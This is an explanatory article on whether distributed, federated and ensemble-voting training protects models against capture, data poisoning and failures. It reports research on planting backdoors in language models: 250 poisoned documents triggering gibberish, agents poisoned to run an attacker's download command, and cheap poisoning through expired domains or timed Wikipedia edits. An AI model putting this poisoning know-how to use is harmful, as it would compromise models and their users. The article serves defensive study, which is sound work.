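# Distributed and federated training as a defence against model capture, data poisoning and single points of failure

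## What is divided in distributed training, and against which dangers

Distributed training means training one AI model on many machines at once. When one company owns all the machines and keeps them in one building, the purpose is speed. But the machines can also belong to different parties, such as hospitals, banks, phone owners and volunteers with a graphics card at home. Then nobody has to hand over all their data, and perhaps no single party has to control the resulting model.

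The best-known form of distributed training is federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). People or organisations keep their own data and send only changes to the model, usually to a central server. The main aims were to protect privacy and move less data. Whether dividing training this way also makes a model harder to manipulate, falsify or shut down depends on what exactly the parties divide among themselves.

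### How many machines train one model

A model, in this context, is a long list of numbers (the weights) plus a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output with them. Training usually begins with random weights. The computer takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, and works out for each weight whether nudging it up would make the error larger or smaller, and how fast. Those slopes together form the gradient. Every weight then moves a little way downhill:

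new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the length of the step. This method is stochastic gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many thousands of times.

The participants in a distributed run are called nodes, and a node can be anything from a phone to a data centre. Each node trains on its data and then proposes a change to the weights, called an update; a gradient is the update from a single step. With a large model, ordinary internet connections are far too slow for every node to send in a gradient after every step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated in its article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train this way over typical home connections.

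McMahan and colleagues let each node take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. They called the method federated averaging. It remains the most common aggregation rule (the formula that combines the nodes' updates into one change to the shared model), according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. One round goes like this:

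1. The server picks a random set of nodes from those available. A phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The server sends these nodes the current weights and a training program.
3. Each node trains on its own examples, often passing over them several times, and ends up with its own version of the weights.
4. Each node sends its version back, or just the difference from the weights it received.
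5. The server averages the versions, giving more say to nodes with more data, and the next round starts from the result.

If node 1 has n₁ examples and arrives at weights w₁, node 2 has n₂ and arrives at w₂, and so on up to node k, and if n is the total number of examples on all the nodes in the round, then

new weights = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

Suppose, for example, that three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patient records train a shared model, and one of its weights starts at 2.00. After local training, the hospitals' values for that weight are 2.60, 2.20 and 1.90. The server averages them in proportion to their record counts: 0.1 × 2.60 + 0.3 × 2.20 + 0.6 × 1.90 = 2.06.

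A single dishonest hospital can distort the new weight in two ways. If the smallest hospital sends 12.00 instead of 2.60, the new weight is 3.00, further than any honest hospital would have moved it. It could also send its true 2.60 but lie about its size. The server never sees the records, so in the plain version of the method it has to trust the reported count. If the smallest hospital claims 9,100 records, its value makes up 91 per cent of the average, and the new weight is 2.55.

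Averaging also depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did clearly better on the full training set than either network alone. The server therefore sends out fresh weights every round, which lets whoever controls it choose the starting weights of every participating node.

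### Four arrangements

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compares federated learning with a range of alternatives. At one end is the single data centre, where up to about a thousand nodes share a very fast network and any node can read any part of the data.

The standard federated setup has a central server and many outside nodes. The nodes may be 2 to 100 organisations, nearly all of which are always online, or they may be phones, potentially billions of them, most of which will take part only once.

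Peer-to-peer training has no central server. Each node trains its own copy of the model, averages its weights with those of a few neighbours, and repeats. If all goes well, the copies gradually converge, though during training no single copy counts as "the model". Avent and colleagues describe the central server as a potential single point of failure, so removing it seems an improvement, but they add that someone still has to choose the model, the algorithm and the settings, and find out what went wrong when training fails. This may well be a central authority.

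In all the federated and peer-to-peer schemes so far, each node trains a complete copy of the model on different data, which is called data parallelism. Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself between nodes. Each layer of a neural network takes in the results of the layer before, so one node can hold the early layers and pass its results to a node that holds the next ones. This lets machines with little memory help train a model that none of them could hold alone. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes training a model with 8.6 billion weights this way over 40 days. The 330 nodes were mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections, and they joined and left freely during the run.

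| Arrangement | Where the data are | Who computes | Who decides what to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | With the owner | The owner's machines | The owner |
| Central server, many nodes | With the nodes | The nodes; the server only averages | Whoever runs the server |
| Peer-to-peer | With the nodes | The nodes | Often still one organiser |
| Model split by layers | Often one common dataset | Each node, for its own layers | Usually whoever designs the run |

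### Data, computation and authority

The table lists data, computation and authority separately because a "decentralised" system can divide one of them while centralising the others. Authority here is the power to choose the code and the data, accept or reject updates, release the weights and stop the run. A company that links five of its own data centres has divided only computation. Standard federated learning divides data and most of the computation but leaves authority with the server. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced federated learning that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". Avent and colleagues write that an attacker who takes over the server can easily damage the model in general or plant specific misbehaviour in it, however many honest phones are taking part.

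*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for training the language models behind Gboard, the Android keyboard. Phones no longer compute updates but upload their training data in encrypted form, and Google's servers do the training inside protected hardware that is meant to keep even the operator from seeing the data. Each upload carries a policy that names the programs allowed to process it, and Google publishes these policies in a public log. Google still calls this federated learning, having redefined the term in 2024 around who controls the data rather than who does the computation. The computation has therefore returned to one company, on as few as 14 machines, although outsiders can check more of what the company runs than before. The published policies constrain Google's authority, but Google does not share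 that authority with anyone. This may be a good trade for privacy, but it does very little to protect against the loss or corruption of the central operator.

### Capture, poisoning and single points of failure

"Model capture" has no settled technical definition. Here it means that one party gains undisclosed or unchecked control over what a model learns, its weights or its use. For example, an engineer captures a model by altering the training code to give it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to serve the engineer's interests. A firm also captures a model if it quietly takes sole possession of weights that a consortium meant to share. A company that trains its own model openly and under outside checks controls the model but has not captured it.

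Poisoning is interference through the material that goes into training. Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the training data. Update poisoning means sending a false or manipulated update, whatever the node's data look like, as the hospital that reported 12.00 did. Because bad data lead to bad updates, Avent and colleagues treated data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. They suspected that tampering with updates directly is the stronger attack, but knew of no proof. Either method can aim to ruin the model's performance overall or to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input is present.

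A single point of failure is a component whose loss or corruption stops or corrupts the whole system. The server in federated learning is a clear example, and it is also an obvious target for anyone trying to capture the model.

Splitting up the data and the work reduces what a would-be captor can seize, but it also creates new ways to poison the model. In a conventional data centre, someone who supplies bad data usually gets one try, before training starts. Avent and colleagues note that a node taking part in many federated rounds can watch the shared weights change and adjust its attack. Keeping data local does not make them perfectly private, since updates can leak information about them.

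How a part fails matters as much as which part fails. A node with a crash fault stops or slows down but sends nothing false. A Byzantine node may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and may shape its false updates to look like honest ones. Crash faults are routine. According to Avent and colleagues, 5 per cent or more of phones drop out of a typical round, and in one of the older Gboard runs that Daly and colleagues report, 6.5 million phones received work at least once and never finished any. In the hospital example, if the smallest hospital crashes, the other two average to 2.00 instead of 2.06, and its 100 patients have no influence on that round. If it turns Byzantine, it can move the average to 3.00, or even to 300. The original federated averaging paper, by McMahan and colleagues, left nodes that never respond or that send corrupted updates outside its scope.

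### When division helps

The claim to test is that dividing training helps only if an attacker must corrupt several parts and those parts fail independently. As a rough illustration, suppose each of ten nodes has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. If the attacker needs only one node, the chance of success is 40 per cent, much worse than the 5 per cent for a single node. If the attacker needs six of the ten, the chance is about three in a million.

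If all ten nodes run the same software package, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has tampered with it, the attacker's chance rises to at least 1 per cent. That is more than three thousand times the earlier figure, even though the attacker still needs six of the ten nodes. Nodes can also lose their independence by renting from the same cloud provider, scraping the same websites or taking instructions from the same organiser, or because one person runs six of them.

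Plain federated averaging does not protect against a dishonest node, which can move the result anywhere by submitting a large enough false update. According to a joint briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency, AEPD (2025), a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data, because there is no central store of it. But they also warn that unless every participant has adequate security, attackers can compromise the whole system through the weakest one.

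### Where it is in use, and at what scale

Federated learning on phones is well established in products, though for small models. Daly and colleagues describe a Japanese-language Gboard model that the older system trained in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. However, the largest models Google has trained on it have 10 million weights, nearly a thousand times fewer than the *Agora* model. Apple has used federated learning for Siri and its keyboard, groups of hospitals have used it for medical records, and banks have used it for fraud detection.

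Training large language models over the internet is newer, and still small in scale but growing fast. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier models. It also estimated that the computation used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, mainly because somebody has to supply the hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supported a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

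Newer runs have not changed the picture much. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest run by compute among those with full figures, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives a total of 4.8 × 10²³ operations, near the top of Epoch AI's range. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) reports a larger model, with 100 billion weights split into 16 stages, but only as an early run. Frontier developers have presumably also moved to larger runs in the meantime.

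Division also wastes computation, and the waste tends to grow with the number of parties. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examined whether a developer could hide a large run from regulators by spreading it over small sites on 100-megabit connections. In Rahman's simulations, 7 sites with full copies of the model kept about 60 per cent of the value of their computation, 101 sites kept 26 per cent and 625 sites kept 15 per cent, mostly because copies that train separately diverge. These figures are extrapolations, which Rahman describes as typically pessimistic. *Agora*, which split its model by layers, reached 63 per cent of the efficiency of a centralised baseline in an actual run.

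## Keeping a run going when machines or sites fail

Dividing a training run helps most clearly against crash faults. In conventional training, one stopped machine can halt many thousands of others.

### Why one failure stops the whole run

In a large data centre, groups of chips each compute a gradient on their own part of the batch, then average the gradients. Every chip needs the average before it can start the next step, so the run moves at the pace of its slowest chip. If one chip fails, the others can't continue, and the operator usually restarts all of them from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers that training needs.

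If a run needs all of its 10,000 machines, and each independently works with probability 0.99999 in a given interval, the chance that the run can proceed is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5 per cent. The run therefore stands still for almost a tenth of the time, although on average only one machine in 100,000 is broken. If the machines are split into eight groups of 1,250 that can work without each other, each group can proceed with probability 0.99999^1,250, so on average about 98.8 per cent of capacity is working. Machines fail as often as before, but a failure now stops only an eighth of the run.

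This calculation leaves out restart time, which also grows with scale. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) give figures from Meta in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. With 32,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), lockstep training still spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful work. With about 100,000, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 useful minutes in 18, or 44 per cent. They therefore divided the run into complete copies of the model that can restart separately. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the useful share to 80 per cent. They settled on 10 to 20 copies, because more copies would mean fewer GPUs for each, making it hard to fit the whole model in memory.

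Runs often fail without any hardware being broken, and restarting on the same machines can then be enough. *Leto* (2026) cites a review of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which such restarts resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a smaller study, with 256 GPUs, in which they resolved 73 per cent.

### Groups that do not wait for each other

Meta's copies still exchange gradients after every step. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo loosens the connection further. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a relative of federated averaging, with many local steps between exchanges. In earlier versions, all the groups still had to wait for each other at every exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed that wait. Their system works as follows:

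1. The operator divides the chips into separate groups, called learners, of which there are eight in most of the experiments. Each learner holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. Inside a learner, the chips still move in lockstep.
2. After every step, each learner reports to a central program, the synchroniser, how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed.
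3. The synchroniser handles the weights in 24 fragments, one per step, so each fragment comes up once every 24 steps.
4. It waits only for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which is usually just one.
5. If there is time to spare before the learners need the result, it allows a short grace period for others to report.
6. It merges the versions of the fragment it has received, giving some learners more weight than others and absent ones none.
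7. It sends the merged fragment back. Each learner overwrites its own version and carries on.

A learner that has been offline briefly resumes with slightly old weights and updates them one fragment at a time. After a long outage, it copies the weights from a healthy learner while the other learners keep training.

The merging weight in step 6 is

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

with both counts starting from the learner's last update to that fragment. Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each, while another has lost half its chips and managed 24 steps of half a million. The second has processed half as many tokens, and half as many per step, so it gets a quarter of the weight.

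The grace period can make a large difference to model quality. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of chips, with the slowest learners 18 per cent behind the fastest before they added some random variation. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the run used 84 per cent of its machine time. With a quorum of one and no grace period, it used 100 per cent, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7 because the synchroniser was mostly merging one learner at a time. Adding the grace period kept machine use at 100 per cent and brought the score back to 37.0.

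*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement, reports a simulated training run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip fails every 26 seconds. The Decoupled DiLoCo system spent 88 per cent of its machine time on useful training, against 27 per cent for a conventional run that halts completely at each failure. A better conventional system, which can drop the broken part and continue with the rest, reached 58 per cent, and that seems the fairer comparison. Splitting the run helps for the same reason as with the 10,000 machines, so eight learners with 1.2 million chips between them do about as well as a single learner with 150,000.

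In real training runs, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Douillard and colleagues also trained models while removing chips according to a simulated schedule of failures, and found little difference in quality. However, a small model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight, so splitting a run further can also reduce model quality.

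Google DeepMind also did a real run, training a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It went about as fast as a run with all eight learners in the same place. It was also more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances, but Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run. Their results for this run concern speed, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when a whole region drops out.

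### Spare copies of each group of layers

Each learner has the whole model, so the others can continue training if one fails. When nodes hold only some of the layers, losing the only node with a particular group of layers (a stage) stops the run. If several nodes hold the same stage, the run can continue when one of them fails.

Suppose a model is split into 16 stages and each node is available 95 per cent of the time. With one node per stage, the whole model is available only 44 per cent of the time. With three nodes per stage, a stage is missing only when all three of its nodes are down, so the whole model is available 99.8 per cent of the time.

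*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that keeps training when nodes fail. The model's layers are divided into stages, and programs called trainers send each small batch of data through them, choosing one node per stage and giving faster nodes more work. If a node doesn't respond, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and sends the batch to another node with the same layers. Every five minutes, a node from the least busy stage can move to the busiest one and copy the current weights from the nodes already there. The run survives as long as there is at least one trainer and every stage has at least one working node.

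Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights this way for about four weeks, on 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could take back at any time. They then replayed 32 hours of the GPUs' arrivals and departures in a simulation. By the last hour, the system ran at 89 per cent of the best possible speed with rebalancing and 45 per cent without it. A later system, *Go With The Flow* (2025), also handles the case where a node finds no other node to take its results. The refusal passes back up the chain to the source, which can postpone the batch until the next round.

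Pluralis built its software on SWARM. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes a public run in which more than 1,700 consumer GPUs trained a model with 7.5 billion weights for over three weeks while nodes joined and left. According to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, a new node takes several hours to synchronise fully, so when a node is lost, the remaining copies of its stage have to keep running until then.

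Spare copies also have to fail independently. In *PHOENIX* (2026), a system that keeps spare copies of training data structures in memory, if each location fails with probability q in a given step and there are k spare copies in separate locations, the chance of losing the original and all the spares is q^(k+1). *All is Not Lost* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) points out that the locations may not be separate, because nodes that share a stage must average their gradients, which is quicker if they are all rented in one place. If demand there rises, the cloud provider may take back every copy at once.

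The run then needs another way to recover the stage. It can go back to a checkpoint and lose the work done since, or it can have each node do the next stage's work as well as its own, which adds a lot of computation. Blagoev and colleagues propose replacing the lost stage with a weighted average of the stages before and after it. This loses information, but neighbouring layers do similar enough work that training recovers. In their tests, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights and simulated network delays, training took up to 12 per cent less time than it did with duplicated work. The method cannot restore two neighbouring stages that are lost at the same time.

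### The central parts that remain

Even with plenty of spare nodes, a run may depend on a few shared services.

| Central part | What it does | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Synchroniser | Merges the learners' weights | Learners can continue alone for a while, but their copies drift apart |
| Storage provider | Keeps checkpoints and the weights that newcomers download | Existing nodes may continue, but newcomers cannot start and a total crash could lose the run |
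| Coordinator | Admits nodes, helps them find each other and tracks progress | Lost nodes go unreplaced; if it also arranges the averaging, training soon stalls |
| Software release | Supplies the code that every node runs | Newcomers cannot install it; a faulty version can stop every node at once |

Google runs its synchroniser on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips, and divides it into one part per learner. This makes a failure less likely, but the learners still depend on the synchroniser. It also holds the current merged weights and signals to the learners when training is over.

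Pluralis removed one central part of its training system but added another. Its *What is Agora?* reports that a September 2026 test run of a 13-billion-weight model no longer needed central trainers, because nodes sent their results directly to each other. But the same upgrade introduced a Metadata Store, which Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes as "a central service" where nodes register, publish their progress and find partners for averaging. In the 7.5-billion-weight run, a directory spread over many machines had done much of this work, and Snewin reports that it became a bottleneck as the run grew. New nodes also need permission from an authorisation server and a snapshot of the weights from a cloud storage service.

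Sometimes storage is the only connection between the nodes. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, 14 Macs generate answers and a single data-centre GPU trains on them, and all data passes through one cloud storage folder. Losing a Mac reduces the output of answers by about a fourteenth, but training stops if the folder or the GPU fails.

A run can depend most on the organiser's own hardware. At one point in the run with 8 billion weights, Pluralis's public dashboard showed that the company was supplying 92 per cent of the computing power. The run could easily have survived losing every volunteer, but losing Pluralis would have left it with 8 per cent of its computing power.

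### What it costs to have no centre

Peer-to-peer exchange removes the synchroniser, one place where an accident or an intruder could stop the run. It also removes an obvious place to stop the run on purpose. Without a synchroniser, the machines take longer to agree on a shared model and may not agree fully.

Suppose four nodes hold the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for one model weight. A server could average them to 4 in one exchange. Without a server, the first two nodes might average with each other and get 2, while the other two get 6. In a second round, each node averages with one from the other pair, and all four reach 4. But if the fourth node drops out between rounds, its intended partner still has 2 while the other two nodes reach 4. The remaining nodes then hold two versions of the model, with no central authority to decide which is right.

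Snewin describes the same problem in the 7.5-billion-weight run. Each node in a stage was responsible for averaging one portion of the gradient, so if one of three nodes dropped out midway through the exchange, a third of the gradient went unaveraged. Some nodes averaged with only 10 per cent of their peers. Failures were so frequent that Pluralis let training continue with mismatched weights instead of repeating the exchange. Every five steps, it averaged a small selection of the weights themselves to reduce the differences between the copies. Saving the model was also awkward because the stages had no common step count, so Pluralis saved each one by clock time.

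Meta's copies also average without a central server, by passing gradients around a ring, but they use a separate service to agree on which copies are healthy. In an emulation of 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that an early version took 9 seconds to reach this agreement, when a whole training step takes about 20. They reduced the agreement time to 0.7 seconds. Pluralis has tried to shorten the wait by letting nodes mix their weights in the background and stop only for a brief exchange of gradients. These delays partly explain why the *Agora* run fell well short of centralised efficiency, though slow connections and unequal machines presumably matter too.

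### Machines that stay up and send wrong numbers

All these systems detect a failure when an expected message does not arrive. Meta's software stops waiting for a GPU after 60 seconds without a response, and a SWARM trainer bans a node that does not respond, but neither check catches a node that responds promptly with wrong numbers.

Faulty chips already corrupt training runs without any malice, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini. In the 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, silent corruption and related numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now looks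 for faulty machines by running identical training on many machines and comparing the results, which is easier for a company that owns them all.

Spare copies do not protect against corrupt weights, and can spread them. A replacement node copies its weights from a neighbour that responds, and if that neighbour's weights are corrupt, the replacement's will be too.

Someone who lied deliberately could do more harm. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the synchroniser accepts each learner's reported token count without checking it, much as the server in the hospital example accepted the reported number of records. A learner that reported ten times its real number of tokens, over the same number of steps, would get a hundred times its proper weight. With seven honest learners of equal size in the run, it would have 93 per cent of the total weight. Google has little reason to worry about this because it owns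 all its learners, but Pluralis has more because it invites strangers to join. In the 7.5-billion-weight run, Pluralis checked that nodes were running the right code, which Snewin calls "a weak form of verification", and it lists defences against hostile nodes as future work.

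## Dividing the data among separate models that vote

The systems described so far combine every node's work into one model, so a node that sends wrong numbers can affect everyone. The alternative is to train several models on separate data and have them vote on each answer. A poisoned example can then corrupt only the model that trained on it, and counting the votes gives a provable limit on what an attacker can achieve.

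### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed this defence for classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. It works as follows:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts, called shards. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
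2. A separate model trains on each shard and never sees the rest of the data.
3. To classify a new image, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins. The classes have numbers, and in a tie the lower number wins.

Adding a poisoned example or deleting an existing one changes one shard, and therefore one model and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different shard.

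The hash must depend only on the example. If the trainer instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, one insertion near the start would push every later example into a different shard and could change all k models. The same shard must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random numbers that training uses.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, and 31 choose "cat" while 19 choose "dog". At worst, each poisoned example turns a cat vote into a dog vote, which cuts the lead of 12 by two. After five changes, cat still wins by 26 to 24. A sixth makes it 25 to 25, and the tie rule decides. In general,

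changes survived = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose. The cat picture survives five changes if "dog" has the lower number and six if "cat" does.

This holds however clever the attacker is, because Levine and Feizi assume that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of the model that trains on it. The same arithmetic therefore works for nodes. If 50 hospitals each train a model on their own records and the vote is 31 to 19, five Byzantine hospitals cannot change the result, whether they poison their data, tamper with their weights or lie about their vote. However, hospitals differ in ways that hashed shards do not, so their honest models will probably disagree more often, leaving smaller leads. The proof also does not protect against a dishonest vote counter.

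### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still provably correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of a single voter | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
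|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. Photographs are harder, so the guarantee is weaker. Nine changes are about 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 usually scores above 90 per cent, so even this much protection lowers accuracy by 20 points or more. Adding shards makes things worse, because weaker models spread their votes across more classes, which shrinks the winning class's lead.

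These figures overstate the danger in one respect. They are calculated as if the attacker could poison the training data differently for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples, and those that change the prediction for one image may not affect another.

The models can regain accuracy if they can safely share some of the training data. When the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn general visual features from all the images, without their labels, and then use only the labels in its own shard. With 1,000 shards, this method reached 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half the test images would still be classified correctly with 392 labels changed. The method depends on clean images, because every model would learn from a poisoned one.

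Overlapping shards also help a little. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. A poisoned example then reaches several voters, but some of them would have picked the wrong class anyway, and the attacker gains nothing by corrupting those. Suppose 1,600 models vote, each piece reaches 32 of them, and the 32 that receive one particular piece split 20 for "cat" and 12 for "dog". Corrupting that piece cuts cat's lead over dog by at most 40 votes, not by the 64 that a worst-case count would assume. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the share of images that the vote provably gets right despite ten changes to the training data from 46.4 to 50.3 per cent, but it needed 1,600 models instead of 50.

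It may not be possible to do much better than voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that with N/n poisoned examples, a random batch of n contains one on average, so the learner can hardly find a clean batch to learn from. If a task takes at least 1,000 clean examples, a training set of 50,000 could tolerate about 50 poisoned ones. Splitting that set among 50 voting models tolerates 25 at most, which is within a constant factor of the conjectured limit.

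Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for a few simple kinds of classification problem, but it remains unproven in general. It concerns attacks on one chosen input, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy. The conjecture also suggests improving the defence by finding models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues doubled the certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic-sign images, with no loss of accuracy, simply by training on altered copies of the images as well.

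### How many documents a real attack needs

The proof assumes that one bad example is enough to take over a model. Real attacks on language models need more, though not many more. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many in the largest such experiments at the time (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

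They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mostly increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

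The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-weight model. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models, and again found that raising the amount of clean data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, made little difference.

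More clean data therefore does little to protect an ordinary model, but it can protect a vote among separate models, because a trainer with twice the data can split it into twice as many shards of the same size.

Suppose it takes 250 poisoned documents to corrupt each of 50 separate models. An attacker would need to corrupt 26 models for a majority, which takes 26 × 250 = 6,500 documents. This assumes that the attacker can aim documents at particular shards, for example by changing a comma until the hash assigns the document to the chosen shard. If the documents fall at random, the attacker needs about 12,500 to get 250 into most of the shards. Both figures are estimates based on one known attack. Even if all 50 models agree, the voting theorem guarantees only that the answer will survive 24 or 25 poisoned documents.

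The figure of 250 is also specific to a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switches the model from English to German.

More harmful backdoors can survive, but they seem to need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the initial training text, about 500,000 documents, and kept all later training clean. When a request contained a file path with the word "anthropic", the largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's download command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols,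 it did so on 10.5 per cent. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts.

It is unclear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the attack grew stronger with model size, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They used poisoned web discussions to make models favour one name over another. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the bias and their largest kept less than 15 per cent.

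### Shards that share their sources

If one organisation pools its data and splits it by hash, a poisoned web page lands in one shard. But if 50 organisations each collect their own data and all download Wikipedia, the same page lands in all 50 datasets. A single edit then counts as 50 poisoned examples, and the lead of 31 to 19 offers no protection.

Poisoning shared sources is cheap. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two methods in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put new content there for everyone who downloads the dataset later. Others use periodic snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, so an attacker can make a harmful edit just before the snapshot, and it stays in the dataset even if an editor soon reverts it. *From AI-Generated Content to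 Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60.

A partial remedy is to hash whole websites instead of single pages, and to make all the organisations use the same assignment. One bad website could then change at most one vote. But the shards would be less alike, and an attacker could still buy 26 domains.

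### Voting on text

Votes from classifiers are easy to count because each classifier outputs one label from a short list. A language model selects each token from a vocabulary of around 50,000, and each token affects all later ones. Two language models can give the same advice in different words and be counted as disagreeing, or give nearly identical instructions that differ in one dangerous detail.

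Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried two ways of voting. In the first, the models vote on each token and wait for the result before continuing, which gives the strongest guarantee but is slow. In the second, each model writes a whole phrase and the models vote on the phrases, which is faster but splits the vote among many slightly different phrases.

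Even token by token, the guarantees weaken quickly as more examples are changed. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 copies of a model with a billion weights on separate shards of human preference data. On average, they could guarantee the first six tokens of a reply against one changed example, but only half a token against nine. A weaker guarantee, that a particular harmful reply would not appear, covered about 20 tokens against one changed example and nine tokens against nine.

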